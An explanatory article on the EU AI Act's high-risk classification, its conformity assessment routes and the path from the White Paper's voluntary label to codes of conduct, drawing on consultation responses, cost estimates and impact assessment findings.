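The Commission dropped the two-criteria definition. Article 6 of the AI Act instead provides two routes into the high-risk class. One covers AI that is a product, or a safety component of a product, for which EU safety laws listed in Annex I already require an outside assessment, such as many medical devices. The other covers the uses listed in Annex III, which fall into eight areas:

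- biometrics
- critical infrastructure
- education
- employment
- essential services
- law enforcement
- migration and border control
- justice and democratic processes

Annex III keeps some of the predictability of a list, but it lists uses as well as sectors. It now directly covers the supermarket's hiring tool, because it includes recruitment by any employer. It also lists tools for assessing someone's risk of becoming a victim of crime and for detecting cheating in tests, which appear to cover AlgorithmWatch's two examples. It includes emergency patient triage but not ordinary appointment scheduling. Under Article 25, a company that repurposes a system for a high-risk use becomes responsible as its provider, which addresses the Scottish Government's concern about systems being put to new uses.

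The Act also has more than two levels, since it bans some practices and imposes transparency duties on certain other systems, such as chatbots. It only partly meets the demand for impact assessments. Article 27 requires public bodies and some private organisations to assess the effects on fundamental rights before using certain high-risk systems, but a supermarket using a hiring tool normally does not have to.

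During the negotiations, legislators added an exemption that was not in the 2021 proposal. A system with a use listed in Annex III is not high-risk if it poses no significant risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. It must meet at least one of four conditions:

- It performs a narrow procedural task.
- It improves the result of work that a person has already finished.
- It detects patterns in past decisions without replacing human judgement.
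- It only prepares for an assessment.

A program that converts CVs into a common format could qualify for the exemption. But the exemption never applies to systems that profile people, and profiling includes using personal data to predict how well someone will work, so the supermarket's scoring tool could not be exempt.

The exemption brings back the problem Access Now described, because the provider decides whether its own system qualifies and has to document the reasons. Authorities can overrule the provider and fine it for misclassifying a system to avoid the rules, but they first have to discover the misclassification. Human control also matters again, despite Belfield and colleagues' objection, because one ground for the exemption is that a system does not materially influence a decision.

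The Act required the Commission to publish guidelines on classification by 2 February 2026, with practical examples of systems that are and are not high-risk. The Commission consulted on them in June and July 2025, and Homo Digitalis (2025) was among those who replied. Respondents could ask for clarification of grey areas and answer open questions about the duties of providers and users, according to Hogan Lovells's *European Commission launches public consultation on high-risk AI systems*. The Commission also invited suggestions for changing Annex III, according to Steptoe's *European Commission launches stakeholder consultation on the EU AI Act’s rules*.

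The Commission missed the February deadline. In 2026, more than six years after the White Paper, it held another consultation, this time on draft guidelines for which systems count as high-risk. ACT's *Stakeholder consultation on the Draft Guidelines for high-risk AI systems* includes the Commission's list of intended participants, which adds citizens to the companies, experts, civil society groups and authorities named in 2025.

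## Checks before sale and a voluntary label

The White Paper proposed a prior conformity assessment for high-risk AI. The assessment could include testing, inspection or certification, and could cover the algorithms and the data used to develop them. If a system failed the assessment because of its training data, the developer might have to retrain it.

EU product law already has two kinds of check before sale. In a self-assessment, the manufacturer examines its own product, documents the evidence and declares that the product complies. In an outside assessment, a separate organisation examines the evidence and can refuse a certificate. That organisation is usually a "notified body", a testing or certification organisation that a national government has approved for the work. Once the product is on sale, market surveillance authorities can inspect it, follow up complaints and order the company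 to withdraw it.

The White Paper suggested that notified bodies could carry out the assessments, but the questionnaire also offered self-assessment.

### What respondents wanted

The Commission asked for the best way to ensure that AI is trustworthy and follows European rules. The summary report gives these shares:

| Answer | Share |
| --- | --- |
| Combination of checks before sale and enforcement afterwards | 62% |
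| Outside assessment before sale | 28% |
| Self-assessment before sale | 21% |
| Market surveillance alone | 3% |

These percentages add up to 114%, even without "other" and "no opinion". All the options belong to one question, so the percentages should be calculated from the same set of respondents. Some respondents must have ticked more than one option, though the form that AmCham EU completed doesn't mention multiple answers.

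The same respondent could therefore appear in more than one row. For example, someone could tick both the combination and outside assessment, to show who should do the checks before sale. The two kinds of assessment received 49% between them, so at least 13% of respondents ticked the combination without indicating who should do those checks. The full feedback that the European Commission published would show how the answers overlap.

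The 62% is good evidence that respondents wanted checks both before and after sale, but it doesn't show who they wanted to do the checking. AmCham EU wanted self-assessment followed by market surveillance, while PICUM, a network that defends the rights of undocumented migrants, wanted a trusted outside assessor. Both positions are consistent with the most popular answer.

According to the Commission, the combination came first in every group, but businesses ranked self-assessment second, ahead of outside assessment. Across all respondents, outside assessment led self-assessment by seven points. If businesses made up 29% of the answers to this question, as they did of all replies, the other respondents taken together must have preferred outside assessment by about ten points or more.

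The written comments were also split. Renda and colleagues counted 32 respondents who asked for independent outside assessments and 29 who wanted to avoid overly burdensome procedures. The 32 included carmakers as well as NGOs that had coordinated their answers. In a separate text box about other enforcement systems, 14 respondents favoured self-assessment, 11 wanted independent bodies or experts to ensure that assessments took place, and 19 wanted an assessment of fundamental rights before release.

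### The case against outside assessment

AmCham EU argued that prior conformity assessments can hold back innovation and deter companies from launching services in Europe. It wanted the law to set out clearly what a risk assessment should involve, let companies check their own systems, and have authorities investigate where they suspected a problem. It thought existing regulators in fields such as medicine, air transport and finance were best placed to do this.

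The US Chamber of Commerce, in a paper that Renda and colleagues quote, said a new assessment regime would likely be a "significant bottleneck" because companies would need regulators' approval before deploying their systems. It argued that small firms without the time or money for this would avoid areas that looked high-risk or launch abroad, leaving European customers with less choice. This objection to outside approval has much less force against self-assessment, which requires paperwork but does not make companies wait for permission.

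The cost estimates partly support the Chamber. Renda and colleagues estimated that an outside examination of one AI system would cost €16,800 to €23,000, or 10–14% of the €170,000 they assumed for its development. This is in addition to the cost of meeting the requirements.

Another route is to have an outside body approve the company's quality management system, the internal procedures it uses to develop and test its products. Setting one up might cost €193,000 to €330,000, plus €71,400 a year to maintain. A large company can spread this over many products, but a start-up with only one AI system, costing €170,000, would spend more on the procedures than on the AI system itself.

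The Commission later used a much lower estimate of €3,000 to €7,500 per product. It covered only a notified body's review of the documents, and the Commission assumed that the companies already had a quality management system.

Renda and colleagues found an extreme shortage of notified bodies with the equipment and qualifications to carry out assessments. These bodies had trouble even estimating a price, because nobody had yet defined the tests. Exhaustive testing of software was considered impossible, so an assessor would have to decide how much evidence was enough. A bottleneck was therefore a realistic worry, at least for the first few years.

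Some respondents objected to checks on training data before launch. They feared a backlog of approvals and preferred to test a system's results after release. Testing results is a sensible addition, since a balanced data set doesn't guarantee fair decisions, but if it happens only after release, the system can treat people unfairly before anyone detects the problem.

Companies in regulated sectors worried about duplication. A car already has to pass strict checks before sale, and a separate AI assessment could require the manufacturer to prove the same things again. The White Paper had already proposed making the AI assessment part of existing procedures wherever they existed. The objection is therefore more a reason to hold legislators to that proposal than to reject prior assessment.

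### The case against self-assessment

People who distrust self-regulation reply that a company that wants to sell a product has an interest in passing it. Market surveillance can correct a lenient self-assessment, but under AmCham EU's proposal somebody must first suspect a problem. A job applicant may never learn that software rejected the application, let alone that it treated a whole group unfairly. The Commission noted in its impact assessment that victims of discrimination often do not know that anyone used AI.

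Outside assessors are not fully independent either, since manufacturers normally pay them. But they have less to gain from any single product than its manufacturer does, and a government can withdraw their approval to carry out assessments.

Neither kind of assessment stays valid if the system changes. At least 16 respondents wanted new risk assessments after changes to a system already on the market, and 13 asked for clearer definitions of terms such as "important change". A company that updates its software every week needs to know which updates require a new assessment.

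### Who checks under the AI Act

The Commission considered self-assessment for all high-risk AI and outside assessment for all of it, and chose a mixture. The AI Act largely keeps that mixture, mainly in Article 43:

| High-risk system | Who assesses it before sale | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Most uses listed in Annex III | The provider | Software that scores job applicants |
| Biometric systems listed in Annex III | The provider if it fully applies official EU standards, otherwise an outside body | Remote face recognition |
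| AI in products under most of the safety laws in Annex I | Whoever the product law requires, often a notified body | Diagnostic software |
| AI in vehicles and aircraft | The authorities and bodies that already approve them | A driver-assistance system |

Under self-assessment, which the Act calls "internal control", the provider verifies its quality management system, compares the technical documentation with the requirements, and checks that it developed the system as documented. It then signs a declaration of conformity and adds the CE mark, the sign that a product meets EU rules. Most providers of Annex III systems must also register them in an EU database, where authorities and the public can look them up.

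A substantial modification requires a new assessment. For systems that keep learning, changes that the provider planned and documented at the first assessment do not count as substantial, which at least partly answers companies' question about updates.

The Act combines prior checks with market surveillance, as the 62% favoured. Most stand-alone systems need only self-assessment, which is closer to the businesses' second choice than to the overall one. The Commission defended self-assessment by arguing that the sector was changing fast and that auditing expertise was only beginning to build up, but it conceded that outside assessment would protect fundamental rights more effectively. The systems that providers assess themselves, such as those for recruitment, mostly threaten rights more than physical safety, so the Act relies on self-assessment where the Commission itself found it weaker.

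Barichella (2025), writing for the Jacques Delors Institute, a think tank, lists the frequent reliance on self-assessment as one of the Act's inadequacies. Article 43 lets the Commission address this without a new law by extending outside assessment to other Annex III uses, though it would have to consider whether notified bodies have the capacity.

The Digital Omnibus on AI, the 2026 law that postponed the requirements, still lets most Annex III providers assess their own systems. In its 2025 proposal for that law, the Commission also wanted to clarify that if a system falls under both annexes, the provider follows the procedure for the product. This might apply to emergency triage software that is also a medical device. *Simplifying European AI Regulation* discusses a larger shift towards sectoral rules, in which the Act's requirements would reach more products only through their own sector's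 legislation, as they do for vehicles and aircraft.

### A label for everything else

Companies could earn the White Paper's voluntary label by meeting either the mandatory requirements for high-risk AI or a similar set written for other AI. Inside Privacy's *European Commission's White Paper on Artificial Intelligence* explains that any supplier of AI that was not high-risk could join, but the requirements would then be binding.

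The scheme would be voluntary, but its rules would bind any company that joined. Customers cannot inspect the software themselves, so they have to rely on the label. If a company could display it and ignore the requirements, customers would soon stop trusting it on anyone's product.

In the questionnaire, 50.5% of respondents considered a label useful or very useful, 34% did not and 15.5% had no opinion. Among those with an opinion, about 60% were in favour. The form offered only "very much", "much", "rather not" and "not at all", so people who thought a label would help a little had to choose between "much" and "rather not". The Commission reports that businesses, citizens and public authorities were more likely to agree, while NGOs were divided.

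The position papers were less favourable towards the voluntary label. At least 52 discussed it, of which at least 21 were sceptical and eight were explicitly in favour. The sceptics included at least 11 business associations and three small firms, while at least four large companies tended to favour the label.

As with the requirements, the questionnaire didn't mention what the label would cost, which may explain part of the difference. The split by company size also makes sense, although the numbers are small. A large company can spread the cost of certification over many sales and may already have the staff to do the work. For a small firm with a harmless product, the label might cost more than it brings in.

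Cost, especially for small firms, was one of the main reasons for scepticism. Other respondents doubted that a label would work. A careless company has little reason to apply for one, so the scheme would mostly certify companies that were already careful.

Some respondents also expected a label to confuse consumers rather than build trust. A shopper who sees no label on a translation app cannot tell whether the app failed the test or the developer never applied. The shopper might also think a labelled low-risk product is safer than an unlabelled medical system, even though the medical system had to meet stricter rules.

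AmCham EU thought a voluntary label might increase trust but found the proposal vague. It asked who would oversee the scheme, what would happen if a company had trouble obtaining the label, and whether the label would become a general requirement for all AI. The last concern is plausible because large customers can make a voluntary certificate a condition of every contract.

Supporters also saw that companies might need a reason to join the label scheme, and the Montreal AI Ethics Institute (2020) recommended strong economic incentives. RAND's *Exploring ways to regulate and build trust in artificial intelligence*, which examines labels and codes of conduct, recommends coordinating such schemes to avoid a confusing collection of them on the market.

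### From the label to codes of conduct

In option 1 of its impact assessment, the Commission considered a voluntary label with no mandatory requirements. Any provider could have applied for this "Trustworthy AI" label, whatever the risk of its system. The provider would have assessed itself against the same five requirements. National authorities would have registered and checked its commitment, monitored it afterwards, and suspended the label or fined the provider if it broke the rules.

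An advantage of the voluntary label was that companies would join only if they expected the benefits to exceed the costs, but nobody could make the providers of dangerous systems apply. The Commission also expected some governments to find a label insufficient and pass their own laws, splitting the EU market. It judged the label no better than inaction for safety and rights, legal certainty or enforcement, and only partly better for creating a single market.

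That left the White Paper's original idea of mandatory requirements for high-risk AI and a label for the rest. The Council, which represents the national governments, had called for such a label in June 2020. Ministries from 14 member states had also called for one, and the European Parliament envisaged one too.

The Commission rejected the voluntary label, partly because of the mixed reactions in the consultation. It thought a label could be too complex and expensive for small firms, and that people might confuse it with the CE mark on high-risk systems. Writing standards for the many kinds of low-risk AI would also take a long time.

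The Commission's preferred option 3+ replaced the label with voluntary codes of conduct, which industry associations would write. A company would assess itself before advertising that it followed a code, and the Commission would neither approve the codes nor enforce them. This is cheaper than a label but gives customers less assurance, because no authority checks the company before it makes the claim.

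Codes of conduct became part of the AI Act as Article 95. The Commission's AI Office and national governments are supposed to encourage them, and a single company can write its own. A code can apply some or all of the high-risk requirements to AI that isn't high-risk, or cover additional matters such as environmental impact and accessibility for people with disabilities. The Act sets no penalty for breaking a code, so enforcement depends mainly on consumer law, which prohibits traders from falsely claiming to have signed one.
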